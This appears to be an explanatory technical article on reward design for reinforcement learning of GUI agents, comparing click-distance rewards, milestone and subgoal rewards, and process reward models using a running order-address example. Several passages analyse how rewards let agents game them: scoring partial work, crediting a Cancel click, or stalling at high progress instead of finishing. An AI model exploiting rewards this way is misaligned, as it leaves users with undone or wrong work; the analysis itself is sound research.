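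However, this formula changes the goal. The milestone rewards of 0.1 from the first worked example fit it if Φ records the furthest milestone reached and λ is 0.4. Every success (1.4) still scores higher than every failure (at most 0.3), but a worse agent can have a higher average reward over many attempts. An agent that completes the task half the time and otherwise reaches no milestones averages 0.70. An agent that completes it only 40% of the time, but types the address in all its failures, averages 0.74. Training would therefore favor the second agent, even though it leaves more customers with the wrong address.

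## How are single clicks and keystrokes rewarded?

A potential function scores each state the agent reaches during an attempt, so the agent has to act in software that responds. When developers train on recorded screens instead, a fixed formula scores how closely the agent's action matches the recorded one. This score is usually the agent's entire reward, because nothing tests whether the task gets done.

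GRPO works much as before, except that each group consists of several answers to one screenshot. Each reward applies to a single action, so credit assignment is no longer a problem.

### UI-R1 and GUI-R1

*UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, March 2025) started this line of work with a reward that has three parts, each worth 0 or 1. The agent earns the format reward for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. It earns the action type reward for choosing the same kind of action as the recorded one, such as a click or a scroll, and the coordinate reward if its click lands inside the box around the right element.

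Training a model with 3 billion parameters on only 136 phone examples took about eight hours on eight consumer graphics cards and raised its accuracy on ScreenSpot from 65.0% to 83.3%. ScreenSpot is a benchmark of single clicks in which the model gets a screenshot and a description of an element, and has to click inside that element. Most of the training examples came from the phone part of ScreenSpot, which inflates the overall figure. But accuracy on web icons, which were not in the training data, rose from 43.2% to 73.3%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens from professional software, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 17.8%.

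UI-R1's instructions describe one action, such as "click Save". A month later, *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also used instructions that describe a whole task, so the agent has to work out the next step from the screen and a list of its earlier actions. It added a reward for typed text and used 3,000 training examples, excluding those the starting model got right in all ten tries or in none.

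The usual measure for such agents is the step success rate, the share of steps on which the action's type and details both match the recording. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that span several apps, the 3-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 26.7% to 41.3%. Ordinary supervised training on the same examples raised it only to 27.3%.

Luo and colleagues also varied the weight of the format reward. With weights of 0.2 for format and 0.8 for accuracy, the model averaged 49.8% across their measures on two benchmarks, compared with 46.5% with the weights reversed. The weights can only matter while some answers are badly formatted. Once every answer in a group has the right format, they all get the same format reward, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the weight on accuracy.

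### Three clicks, scored

*HiconAgent* is a later agent with a finer reward for clicks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiconAgent*, add three terms:

r = rᶠ + rᵗ + rᵛ

The first two are the format and action type rewards, each 0 or 1. The last, the action value reward, depends on the type of action:

- For a click, it is 1 − d, where d is the distance between the agent's click and the recorded one.
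- For typed text, it is 1 if the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the recorded text, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- For a scroll, the direction has to match exactly.
- For an action with no details, such as pressing the back button, the right type is enough.

In the last step of the order-1042 task, the recorded action is a click on Save. Screen coordinates run from 0 to 1 in both directions, and Cancel sits a tenth of the screen's width to the left of Save. The agent gives three answers, all correctly formatted clicks. The last two columns compare GRPO's advantages under this reward with those under UI-R1's binary version.

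| Click | d | rᶠ + rᵗ | rᵛ | Total | Advantage | Advantage, hit-or-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save, slightly off center | 0.02 | 2 | 0.98 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +1.41 |
| Cancel | 0.10 | 2 | 0.90 | 2.90 | +0.62 | −0.71 |
| A menu across the screen | 1.00 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

The hit-or-miss reward gives both misses the same score. The distance reward ranks them, but the wild click lowers the group's mean so much that the click on Cancel scores above it. Training would then make clicking Cancel more likely, even though it discards the new address.

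The rule for typed text has a similar weakness. Suppose the recorded address is "12 High Street Leeds" and the agent types "14 High Street Leeds". If F1 compares words, three of the four match, so the score is 0.75 and the agent gets the full reward for entering the wrong address.

### Rewards that fall off with distance

A hit-or-miss reward wastes information because a click one pixel outside a button scores the same as a click on the other side of the screen. If every answer in a group misses, GRPO has nothing to compare. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replace the hard edge with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centered on the element:

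R_point = exp( −½ [ (Δx / σₓ)² + (Δy / σᵧ)² ] )

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the element's center. The widths of the curve are σₓ = α · width and σᵧ = α · height, with α = 0.5, so the reward falls more slowly with distance for larger elements. The model predicts a box and clicks its center, so a second term, the coverage reward, measures how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, treating both as bell curves. A box with the right center but twice the width and height gets 0.8 for coverage. The total reward is the sum of the two terms.

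Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *FDC-Ground*, use the distance d in pixels and add a bonus for a hit:

R = (1 − d / d_max) · e^(−kd) + 0.5 if the click is inside the box

R = (1 − d / d_max) · e^(−kd) otherwise

The constant k is 0.004 and d_max is the screen's diagonal. The exponential keeps the reward at a given distance fairly steady across screen sizes. At 300 pixels, the reward rises only from 0.21 to 0.27 as the diagonal grows from 1,000 to 3,000 pixels, while a reward that falls with the square of the distance rises from 0.49 to 0.81.

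The next table applies the three rewards to a 20-by-20-pixel icon and an 800-by-100-pixel banner on a 1,920-by-1,080 screen. Each click is level with the element's center but too far to the right. "Gaussian" means R_point alone.

| Distance from center | Icon: hit-or-miss | Icon: Gaussian | Icon: FDC-Ground | Banner: hit-or-miss | Banner: Gaussian | Banner: FDC-Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
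| 9 pixels | 1 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| 11 pixels | 0 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 30 pixels | 0 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 401 pixels | 0 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The Gaussian reward has no jump at the edge of the element, so a click outside the element can score higher than one inside it. With α = 0.5, a click just inside a corner gets about 0.37, while a click just outside the middle of a side gets about 0.6. FDC-Ground's bonus makes this less likely, but a click inside a wide banner near one end can still score lower than a click outside it, just above the middle of its top edge.

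Tang and colleagues' argument that the Gaussian guides the model from anywhere on the screen holds for the banner, but hardly for the icon. At 100 pixels from the icon's center, R_point is e⁻⁵⁰, which is effectively zero, so if all the answers are that far off, the point reward gives no more guidance than a binary hit-or-miss reward. FDC-Ground still rewards a click at 100 pixels (0.64) more than one at 300 (0.26).

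InfiGUI-G1 tackles wild misses differently, by letting the model propose several candidate clicks in one answer and rewarding the set. More guesses make at least one hit more likely. Zeng and colleagues measured a similar effect with separate answers. When they sampled 32 answers to each prompt, at least one was right for 73% of prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model and 78% with a 7-billion-parameter one. A reward for sets of clicks has to penalize extra guesses, or the model could scatter them over the whole screen. The right guess's position in the list also matters, because an agent at work can't try every guess when one might land on a Cancel button.

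### Do continuous rewards train better models?

Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 examples and tested several versions of the reward on ScreenSpot-v2, a corrected edition of ScreenSpot.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 88.8% |
| Hit-or-miss | 87.4% |
| Gaussian with the same width for every element | 87.8% |
| Gaussian inside the element, zero outside | 88.4% |
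| Coverage reward only | 90.2% |
| Point reward only | 92.1% |
| Point and coverage rewards | 93.3% |

The model trained with the full reward scores 5.9 points higher than the one trained with the hit-or-miss reward, but only 4.5 points higher than the untrained model. The other 1.4 points come from hit-or-miss training making the model worse. The comparison among the Gaussian versions is more informative, where giving partial credit to misses and matching the curve to the element's size each add about 5 points.

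Smaller differences in these results may be noise. The same paper reports 93.3% for α = 0.5, which makes the curve half as wide as the element, but 91.4% in another test of a curve with that width. Unless one of the descriptions is wrong, two runs of the same design differed by 1.9 points.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the full Gaussian reward raised accuracy from 26.8% to 47.5%. SE-GUI, a model of the same size trained on about 3,000 examples with a plain distance reward, reached 47.3%. So the Gaussian reward's advantage over simpler continuous rewards shrinks from 3 points on ScreenSpot-v2 to 0.2 points on the harder ScreenSpot-Pro.

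FDC-Ground also found that a distance reward beat hit-or-miss training. On ScreenSpot, the exponential distance reward gave 85.9% and hit-or-miss training 74.4%. The hit-or-miss baseline again looks weak, because the 7-billion-parameter model apparently used in this comparison scores 84.7% before either kind of training.

Zeng and colleagues also noticed that a miss can get a positive advantage. They drop any answer whose advantage has the wrong sign, meaning a miss above the group's mean or a hit below it, and train on the few remaining answers with the largest advantages. In the three-click example, this would remove the click on Cancel from the update. If every answer misses, they keep them all eligible, so the model can still learn which misses were closer. With this method, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 88.1%. Part of that gain came from drawing more answers and training only on those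 with the largest advantages, which alone gave 86.7%.

*GuirlVG* (Kang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found opposing evidence when it compared four rewards on ScreenSpot with the same data and number of training steps. IoU, in the first two rows, is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

| The model predicts | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A box | 1 if IoU is above 0.5 | 79.9% |
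| A box | The IoU itself | 81.6% |
| A point | 1 if within 80 pixels of the center | 82.7% |
| A point | 1 if inside the element | 83.4% |

The hit-or-miss reward did best. This doesn't directly contradict Tang and colleagues, because none of the alternatives was a Gaussian reward. The two IoU results support their case, since the continuous version beat the threshold version by 1.7 points. But rewarding a click inside the element, which is what the benchmark measures, helped more than making the reward smooth.

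Hit-or-miss rewards are also less sparse for single clicks than for whole tasks. Kang and colleagues' model was already right 72.6% of the time before training. If every example were equally hard, 85% of its groups of six answers would contain both hits and misses. Hit-or-miss rewards therefore waste information mostly on hard examples, such as tiny icons in professional software.

### Training too hard on the reward

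Over-optimization happens when training keeps raising the reward after the behavior it stands for has stopped improving. GRPO guards against this with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, called the KL penalty, whose weight is β. Kang and colleagues suspected that answers with high rewards were the likeliest to cause over-optimization. They made the penalty proportional to the reward:

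J = A − (r / m) · β · D_KL

A is the answer's advantage, r is its reward, m is the highest possible reward (here 2), and D_KL measures how far the model has drifted. A correctly formatted answer gets the full penalty if its click is correct and half the penalty if its click is wrong.

| Penalty | β | Accuracy on ScreenSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.04 | 83.4% |
| Constant | 0.0001 | 85.6% |
| None | 0 | 84.7% |
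| Proportional to the reward | 0.0001 | 87.4% |
| Proportional to the reward | 0.000001 | 77.5% |

The evidence for over-optimization is indirect. Kang and colleagues show that accuracy changes a lot with the strength of the penalty, but not that the reward rises while accuracy falls. Training was probably unstable for other reasons as well. A penalty with β = 0.000001 should give about the same result as no penalty, but it scored 7 points lower. Raising the group size from six to eight, which should make the comparisons within a group more reliable, also lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Given swings of that size, the new penalty's gain of 1.8 points is weak evidence.

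A reward can also encourage the wrong habit without over-optimization. In this line of work, the model earns a format reward for writing out its reasoning before it clicks. When Tang and colleagues required such reasoning, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 was 88.7%, compared with 93.3% without it. Finding a button from a description seems to depend mostly on perception, though choosing the next step of a long task may well be different.

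### Agreement with a recording is not completion

The main objection to all these rewards is that they measure agreement with one demonstration. In the order-1042 task, the recorded agent presses Enter to search for the order. Another agent might click the magnifying glass beside the search box, which works equally well. HiconAgent's reward would give that click 1 point out of 3, for its format, the same as a click on "Log out". If other answers in the group press Enter, GRPO would make the model less likely to click the magnifying glass.

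The rewards can also be too generous. At the last step, the recorded screen always shows the right address, so the agent gets the full reward for clicking Save even if it would have typed the wrong address three steps earlier. An agent trained on single screens never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. Luo and colleagues suggest this as a reason their model didn't learn to backtrack and correct its errors.

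The benchmarks share these faults because they also compare actions with recordings. Lu, Chai and colleagues tested UI-R1 on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks in which many clicks had no box to check against. They followed an earlier convention and accepted any click whose distance from the recorded one was within 14% of the screen size. A click on Cancel, 10% away, would have counted as correct.

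An agent can score highly partly because it is familiar with a particular dataset's conventions. Zhou, Chen and colleagues report that InfiGUI-3B matches 71.1% of steps on AndroidControl but only 33.2% on GUI-Odyssey. In the same comparison, UI-AGILE, whose click reward depends on distance, matches fewer steps on all three benchmarks than the 7-billion-parameter GUI-R1, which used a hit-or-miss reward. The two agents had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The paper's own agent, HiconAgent, does well on all three benchmarks, with 50% to 52%, but its ablations suggest that much of this comes from better use of earlier screenshots and actions.

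Step accuracy gives only a rough estimate of success on live tasks. The 7-billion-parameter GUI-R1 matches 51.7% of steps on AndroidControl's whole-task instructions. At that rate, if it had to match the recording at every step, it would complete a five-step task less than 4% of the time. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the 0.9ⁿ model, and it also counts valid actions that differ from the recording as failures.

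A rough comparison suggests that accurate clicking is far from enough to complete tasks. UI-TARS-7B clicks the right element 91.6% of the time on ScreenSpot-v2. If clicking were the only difficulty, an agent that accurate would complete a six-step task, the median length in OSWorld, about 59% of the time. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the successor to UI-TARS-7B, completed 22.4% of the tasks when Cui and colleagues tested it on OSWorld-Verified. The tests use different screens and slightly different models, but most of the gap presumably comes from deciding what to click, which ScreenSpot doesn't test.

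### Simulating live attempts from recordings

Semi-online methods try to get some of the benefits of live training without running any software. *SOLAR-RL* describes the best-known of these, *UI-S1* (2025), as simulating live attempts from recorded ones. The agent works through a recorded task in order instead of answering questions about isolated screens. When it departs from the recording, its Patch Module corrects the deviation so the attempt can continue. For example, if the agent clicks the wrong row in the order list, a mistake that might have made a live attempt fail, the simulation can return it to the recorded path and continue to the address form.

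The 7-billion-parameter *UI-S1* model had the best results among open models of its size on multi-step benchmarks, both recorded and live, and did no worse on single steps. The live results matter most because they don't depend on agreement with a recording. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) builds on the same approach but argues that one reward for a whole attempt is too sparse for long GUI tasks, so it divides credit among the steps according to the outcome.

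The recording has no screen from after a click on the magnifying glass, so a simulation based on it has to treat that click as a deviation, even though the live shop would have shown the same search results.

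## How can progress through a task be measured?

In live software, a reward for progress needs milestones and a way to detect when the agent reaches them, because it can't rely on matching recorded clicks. Developers have taken milestones from the agent's successful attempts, from a large model's plan for the task, and from software they built themselves, where a program can read the true state.

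### Milestones from successful attempts

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents on AndroidWorld with a method called ADMIRE.

1. Once an attempt at a task succeeds, GPT-4o reads the descriptions of its actions and lists the essential ones. It replaces details with placeholders. For order 1042, the list might be "open order NUMBER", "click Edit", "enter ADDRESS" and "click Save".
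2. When a later attempt succeeds, GPT-4o compares it with the list and revises the list if the new route is clearly better.
3. At each step of a new attempt, a small language model turns the description of the agent's action and the next milestone on the list into vectors. If their cosine similarity, a measure of how close the two texts are in meaning, is above 0.75, the step counts as a hit, and ADMIRE moves on to the following milestone. The agent can't hit milestones out of order.
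4. Each step gets a milestone reward m, which depends on whether the whole attempt succeeded:

In a success: m = s at a hit, and 0 at other steps

In a failure: m = k/K + 0.5s at a hit, and k/K at other steps

Here, s is the similarity, K is the number of milestones on the list, and k is the number the agent has reached so far. The total reward for a step is the terminal reward plus 0.3 times m, with a penalty for badly formatted actions. GRPO then compares all steps in the group with one another, so each step gets its own advantage.

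ADMIRE uses different formulas for successful and failed attempts. Every step of a successful attempt already earns the terminal reward, even the wasted steps, so ADMIRE adds a bonus only for the steps that mattered. A failed attempt would otherwise earn nothing, so ADMIRE gives it credit for how far it got. With a similarity of 0.8, a hit in a successful attempt earns 1.24 and the other steps earn 1. No step of a failed attempt can earn more than 0.45.

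Comparing texts is fast but error-prone. On 500 hand-labeled pairs of actions and milestones, it took 11 seconds and was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 780 seconds and 85.4% for GPT-4o. If ADMIRE misses one milestone, it also can't credit any later ones in that attempt.

Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE against a terminal reward alone and against a process reward in which GPT-4o judged whether each step helped. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model. MobileMiniWob++ is a set of 92 short tasks that the agent didn't train on.

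| Reward | AndroidWorld | AndroidWorld, hard tasks only | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.8% | 14.3% | 57.6% |
| Terminal reward alone | 39.7% | 9.5% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 14.3% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 19.0% | 61.1% |

The striking result on hard tasks is based on very few tasks. The percentages are consistent with a set of 21, of which the agent solved three before training, two after training with the terminal reward, and four after training with ADMIRE. The breakdown by difficulty also doesn't quite match the overall scores. For the agent trained with the terminal reward, the breakdown works out to 42 of the 116 tasks solved, while the overall score works out to 46. The results on MobileMiniWob++ are better evidence that ADMIRE helps, because the terminal reward made the agent worse on unfamiliar tasks and ADMIRE made it better.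 ADMIRE also added only 13% to the training time, whereas the process reward more than doubled it.

Most of the benefit seems to come from crediting failed attempts. When Zheng and colleagues removed the k/K credit from failures, performance fell more than with any other change they tried. Adding the same credit to successes also lowered performance, but by less. They had designed the weight of 0.3 to shrink by 1% per epoch so that the terminal reward would gradually count for more. Removing this decay didn't lower performance on AndroidWorld, and it slightly raised the score on MobileMiniWob++, to 62.0%.

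The evidence for updating the milestones is weaker. With a fixed list written by people, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2% across the two benchmarks, compared with 52.6% with ADMIRE. The gap was larger for a 3-billion-parameter model (42.0% against 44.3%). In a task to delete a note, agents trained with a fixed list kept reaching the first two milestones but rarely the last two, because their route no longer matched the list. For the larger model, the main advantage of ADMIRE over a fixed list is that it doesn't need people to write the milestones.

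### A reward that never goes down

ADMIRE's count of milestones can't fall, so an agent keeps its credit after undoing its work. Suppose two attempts at the order-1042 task both fail after 12 steps. One never finds the order and earns nothing. The other opens the order at step 5, opens the edit form at step 7 and types the new address at step 10, but then clicks Cancel and stops. If each hit has a similarity of 0.8, GRPO gives these advantages:

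| Step in the better attempt | Milestone reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4: looks for the order | 0 | −0.64 |
| 5: opens the order | 0.65 | +1.20 |
| 10: types the address | 1.15 | +2.61 |
| 11: clicks Cancel | 0.75 | +1.48 |

Clicking Cancel gets a larger advantage than opening the order, and the four correct steps before that are discouraged. The weight of 0.3 doesn't help, because GRPO divides it out. A successful attempt in the same group would correct much of this, since each of its steps earns at least 1.

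ADMIRE also has no milestones for a task until the agent has completed it once. It had milestones for 83.8% of the training tasks by epoch 100 and for 92.7% by the end of training. On the remaining tasks, the agent had only the terminal reward and never earned it.

### Subgoals proposed in advance

A large model can propose subgoals before the agent has ever succeeded. In MiRA, Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the instruction and the first page, and it returned a short list of subgoals. For "Tell me the grand total of invoice 000000002", the subgoals were to go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro also checked which subgoals the agent had completed.

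Completed subgoals would make progress jump from one level to the next. MiRA smooths the jumps by drawing a straight line between them. If the agent completes subgoal j at step tⱼ and the next one at step tⱼ₊₁, the progress label at a step t between them is:

p(t) = [ j + (t − tⱼ) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) ] / K

The paper works through a successful attempt with three subgoals. The agent completes them at steps 2, 4 and 6, then scrolls, checks its work and exits at step 9. MiRA treats the last subgoal as complete only at step 9, so that the labels keep rising until the attempt ends:

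| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals completed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress label | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1 |

The labels rise at every step, even if the agent does something pointless. A wasted scroll at step 5 would still count as 0.07 of the task. Such errors may average out over many attempts if the wasted steps differ between attempts, but a pointless step that most successful attempts share would still be counted as progress.

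Wang and colleagues then trained a model, the potential critic, to predict the label from the instruction, the actions so far and the current page. They trained it first on attempts at 1,237 tasks and kept updating it as the agent learned. The critic supplies the dense reward:

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

Here r is the terminal reward, P is the critic's estimate of progress, and α is 0.3. Since the reward depends on the change in P, clicking Cancel would lower the reward, provided the critic's estimate falls when the agent loses progress.

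### How well do subgoals predict success?

The share of subgoals completed is a good way to rank attempts. Wang and colleagues compared this share with whether the attempt succeeded and found an AUROC of 0.84. This means that a randomly chosen successful attempt has a higher share than a randomly chosen failed one about 84% of the time, counting ties as half.

Subgoal completion is a poor way to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded. Only 60% of successful attempts had completed every subgoal, partly because the agent sometimes found another route. All these figures may be optimistic, because the team revised the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro until the subgoals did well on this kind of test, and because the attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA.

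With MiRA, a model with 12 billion parameters improved from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. Most of that gain came from supervised training on demonstrations, which brought the model to 30.9% before reinforcement learning with MiRA added the other 12 points. The earlier WebRL method reached 35.1% from the same starting point.

Removing only the potential critic tests the dense reward more directly. Without it, the agent stopped improving at about 35%, so the dense reward accounts for about 8 points, or 13 tasks, averaged over three runs. The training method mattered about as much. Under a more common rule for updating the policy, the agent reached only about 33% even with the dense reward.

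MiRA also changed how the agent failed. The agent got stuck partway through a task in about 33% of attempts after supervised training alone, and in about 21% after MiRA. But after MiRA it stopped at the wrong place or with the wrong answer more often than before, in about 31% of attempts. Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in the other agents they trained, and they blame it partly on a judge that accepted attempts for reaching the right page and didn't check the answer. Subgoals seem to help an agent reach the end of a task more than they help it finish correctly.

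### Does MiRA's reward leave the goal unchanged?

Wang and colleagues say that their subgoals don't change what the agent is ultimately trained to do. The shaping theorem requires two things for this to hold, a discount factor in the formula and a potential of zero wherever an attempt ends, and MiRA's formula has neither. The paper's appendix proves that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but only for the standard formula, not the one MiRA uses.

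The missing discount factor matters little. With γ = 0.99, opening the edit form and cancelling would earn the agent less than a thousandth of a point each time. The final potential matters more. If γ = 1, the rewards for an attempt add up to:

R = 1[task completed] + 0.3[P(final state) − P(first state)]

An agent that types the new address but stops before saving it might end at P = 0.75. If P was 0 at the start, it earns 0.225, compared with 0 from the terminal reward alone. So MiRA, like TEV, rewards partial completion even when the agent doesn't finish the task.

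One argument in the paper is that a separate value critic, which predicts the chance of success, learns only from the terminal reward. That is true of the value critic but not of the policy, whose advantage is:

A = w[r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − w)[G − V(s)]

V is the value critic's prediction, w is a weight between 0 and 1, and G is the discounted sum of the shaped rewards r′ from this step onward. The dense reward enters both halves of the formula, through r′ and G, and training V on success alone doesn't remove it. The paper also argues that the subgoals are safe because they correlate with success. Correlation makes the subgoals better guidance, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

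The claim is therefore wrong as stated, although the same paper says earlier that MiRA gives up the strict guarantee. Despite the change to the goal, the agent improved on the benchmark, which counts only completed tasks. None of the five training variants in the paper's ablation sets the final potential to zero, so it is unclear whether the agent would have improved as much that way.

### Reading progress from the true state

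Developers do not need to estimate progress if they generate the task from its answer. Hu and colleagues do this in TEV for command-line tasks. A program creates a complete, correct set of data, such as a shop's customers, products and sales. It writes the data to files, then damages the files in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. The agent has to repair the damage and build a clean database. Because the program has the correct answer for every stage, it can score partial work exactly.

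Each task has a set of stages V, such as loading the sales records or computing the totals. A scorer compares the agent's files with the hidden data and gives each stage v a score from 0 to 1. Progress is the weighted sum:

Φ(s) = Σ w(v) · c(v, s)

The weights w(v) add up to 1, and c(v, s) is the lowest score among stage v and the stages it depends on. Suppose the sales records have a weight of 0.4 and a score of 0.5, while the table links and the totals each have a weight of 0.3 and a score of 1. If each stage depends on the one before, all three count as 0.5, and Φ is 0.5. A plain weighted sum would give 0.8, even though the later stages depend on faulty records.

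An attempt receives a reward of 1 for passing the final check, plus 0.25 times the final value of Φ. Hu and colleagues calculate that the less successful of two agents can get a higher average reward only if their success rates differ by less than 0.25/1.25, or 20 percentage points, and its failed attempts progress much further than the other agent's. With MiRA's weight of 0.3, the same calculation gives a limit of about 23 points.

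They also measured how much information progress adds when no attempt succeeds. Two models made eight attempts each at 12 versions of a data-warehouse task. All 192 attempts earned a terminal reward of 0, but in each of the 24 groups of eight, the attempts ended with different values of Φ. In one group, five attempts ran out of room for text, two submitted incomplete work, and one built the whole warehouse but never submitted it.

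Training the 9-billion-parameter model with a terminal reward alone, as a control, left its average score unchanged. The control also used more compute, at 16.7 GPU-hours per training step compared with 9.0 for the progress reward, presumably because it had to discard and redraw more tied groups. The model trained on the progress reward fully solved two of the 18 test tasks at least once in five tries, and the control solved one.

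Another variant rewarded the agent at every turn for its current level of progress instead of for the change in progress. The agent's average score was the same, 0.29, but it solved only one task, and more of its attempts ran out of space before submitting anything. This kind of reward gives an agent a reason to stay at a high level of progress instead of finishing. ADMIRE rewards failed attempts in much the same way, through k/K, although its limit of 20 steps leaves less room for delay.

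### Progress on generated websites

The same idea can work for a GUI if developers also generate the website. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 500 websites for purposes such as shopping, banking and healthcare, each with 15 to 30 pages and its own database. At first, an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks on these sites because of broken links, missing buttons and similar faults. Automatic checks and repairs raised that share to 94.8%.

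For each task, the system turns the condition for success into simple tests of the site's state, each of which is either true (1) or false (0). Progress is their weighted average:

Ψ(s) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s) / Σ wᵢ

The reward for a step from s to s′ is:

r = 1[task completed in s′] + α[Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)] − ρε − η

Here φᵢ is the result of test i and wᵢ its weight. ε is 1 if the site rejected a change the agent tried to make and 0 otherwise, ρ is the size of that penalty, and η is a small cost for every step. (The paper writes γ for ρ, but γ is the discount factor here.)

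For order 1042, the tests might be whether the agent has visited the order's page, whether the edit form contains the new address, and whether the database contains it. But saving the address closes the form, so the second test would become false just as the agent succeeds, and Ψ would stop at two-thirds. A better second test is whether the new address is in the form or in the database. Testing whether the form has ever contained the address would also let Ψ reach 1, but Ψ would then not fall if the agent clicked Cancel.

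Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train an agent with fewer than 10 million parameters. On generated sites it hadn't seen, it completed 58.7% of tasks when trained with the dense reward and 42.6% with the terminal reward alone. This is the largest gain from measuring progress among the methods here, but the model is tiny and the test sites came from the same generator as the training sites. Checking that each task could be completed mattered even more than the dense reward. Without that check, the agent's success rate fell to 38.5%, even with the dense reward.

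### When an attempt looks nearly finished but fails

One way to test a progress measure is to calculate the share of attempts with high progress scores that fail. These high-progress failures are most harmful when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO then ranks the attempts by progress score alone.

In MiRA's validation data, 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task. In TEV, Φ reaches 1 only if the final check would accept the agent's files, so an attempt with a full score can fail only if the agent never submits its work, as happened in the data-warehouse example. The tests on generated websites fall between these two. They check the database, so a wrong address can't pass as the right one, but each test covers only a necessary condition. If the agent also changes order 1041 and no test covers that, its progress score stays the same.

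ADMIRE is the most exposed to this problem because its milestones contain placeholders. An agent that opens order 1041, clicks Edit, enters a wrong address and clicks Save meets every milestone, since "open order NUMBER" and "enter ADDRESS" fit any order and any address. AndroidWorld's checkers would still mark the attempt as a failure, but in a group with no successes, its steps would earn the highest rewards. Zheng and colleagues had people rate the milestones, and 87.7% were rated good or perfect. The raters judged whether the steps were real, in a sensible order and at the right level of detail, not whether an agent could follow them and still fail.

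### When a shortcut skips the milestones

The opposite error is to give a good attempt too little credit. Suppose ADMIRE's list for order 1042 begins with "search for order NUMBER", but the agent instead opens the order by typing its URL into the browser. ADMIRE can't match any later milestone until the search is matched. If the agent then enters the new address but fails to save it, its progress is zero. If it saves the address, each of its steps earns 1, while agents that took the longer route earn up to 1.3 for steps that hit a milestone. GRPO would then favor the longer route until GPT-4o revises the list.

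MiRA's low recall suggests that this is common, since 40% of successful attempts didn't complete every subgoal, though the model that checks subgoals may have misjudged some of them. Tests on generated websites have the same weakness when they require a visit to a particular page. TEV avoids it because its progress score, Φ, depends only on the files and not on how the agent produced them.

TEV's approach suits tasks whose results accumulate and stay in place. For example, creating a project and adding three members leaves four results that a program can check. Changing one address leaves only one, so the score would jump from 0 to 1 when the agent clicks Save and would help no more than a terminal reward. To measure progress before that, the designer would have to check temporary states too, such as the contents of the edit form, and these again depend on the route the agent takes.

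The choice also depends on what developers have access to. ADMIRE needs a verifier and at least one success per task, so it suits tasks that an agent can already do occasionally. MiRA needs neither a previous success nor access to the database, so it is the only one of these methods that could readily work on someone else's website. But it needs a strong model to check the subgoals, and Wang and colleagues point out that it doesn't help an agent that can't reach the first subgoal. Reading the true state gives the most trustworthy score and works before any attempt has succeeded, but developers can do this only in software they control. TEV also requires someone to write and test a new generator for each kind of workflow.

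## Can a model score each step as it is taken?

Milestones and subgoals mark only a few points in a task, so most clicks are not scored individually. A process reward model scores every step. It doesn't need a list of milestones or access to the database, so it can score steps in almost any software. Many of these scores are wrong, though, and models tend to catch more bad steps when they are also given the agent's later steps.

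### What the model receives and returns

A typical process reward model receives the user's instruction, the agent's earlier actions, its latest action, and the screenshots before and after that action. When the agent clicks Edit in the order-1042 task, the model receives the order page, the position of the click, and the edit form that opened. It may return a 1 or 0, a graded score, or a label such as "useful" or "redundant", often with a written reason.

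Some designs leave out the later screenshot because they score actions that the agent has only proposed. Others score all the steps together after the attempt has ended.

### A correct step may not make success more likely

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) calls a step correct if it raises the probability that the attempt will succeed, and incorrect if it lowers that probability. A redundant step leaves the probability unchanged. People who label steps can't measure this probability, so in effect they judge whether the step was a sensible move toward the goal.

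That judgment can differ from the change in probability, which also depends on how well the agent will handle the remaining steps. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026), a study of agents that repair computer networks, defines the value of an action as:

â = V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

Here V(s) is the probability that this particular agent will finish the job from state s.

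Suppose an agent that has opened order 1042 saves the right address 40% of the time. It clicks Edit in 95% of attempts, after which its chance of success is 42%. If it clicks anything else, it usually gets lost, and its chance is 2%. Clicking Edit is correct, but it raises the chance of success by only 2 percentage points because the agent nearly always does it. A wrong click lowers the chance by 38 points. Another agent might never scroll down far enough to find the Save button. Its chance of success is zero throughout, so typing the right address is correct but doesn't raise it.

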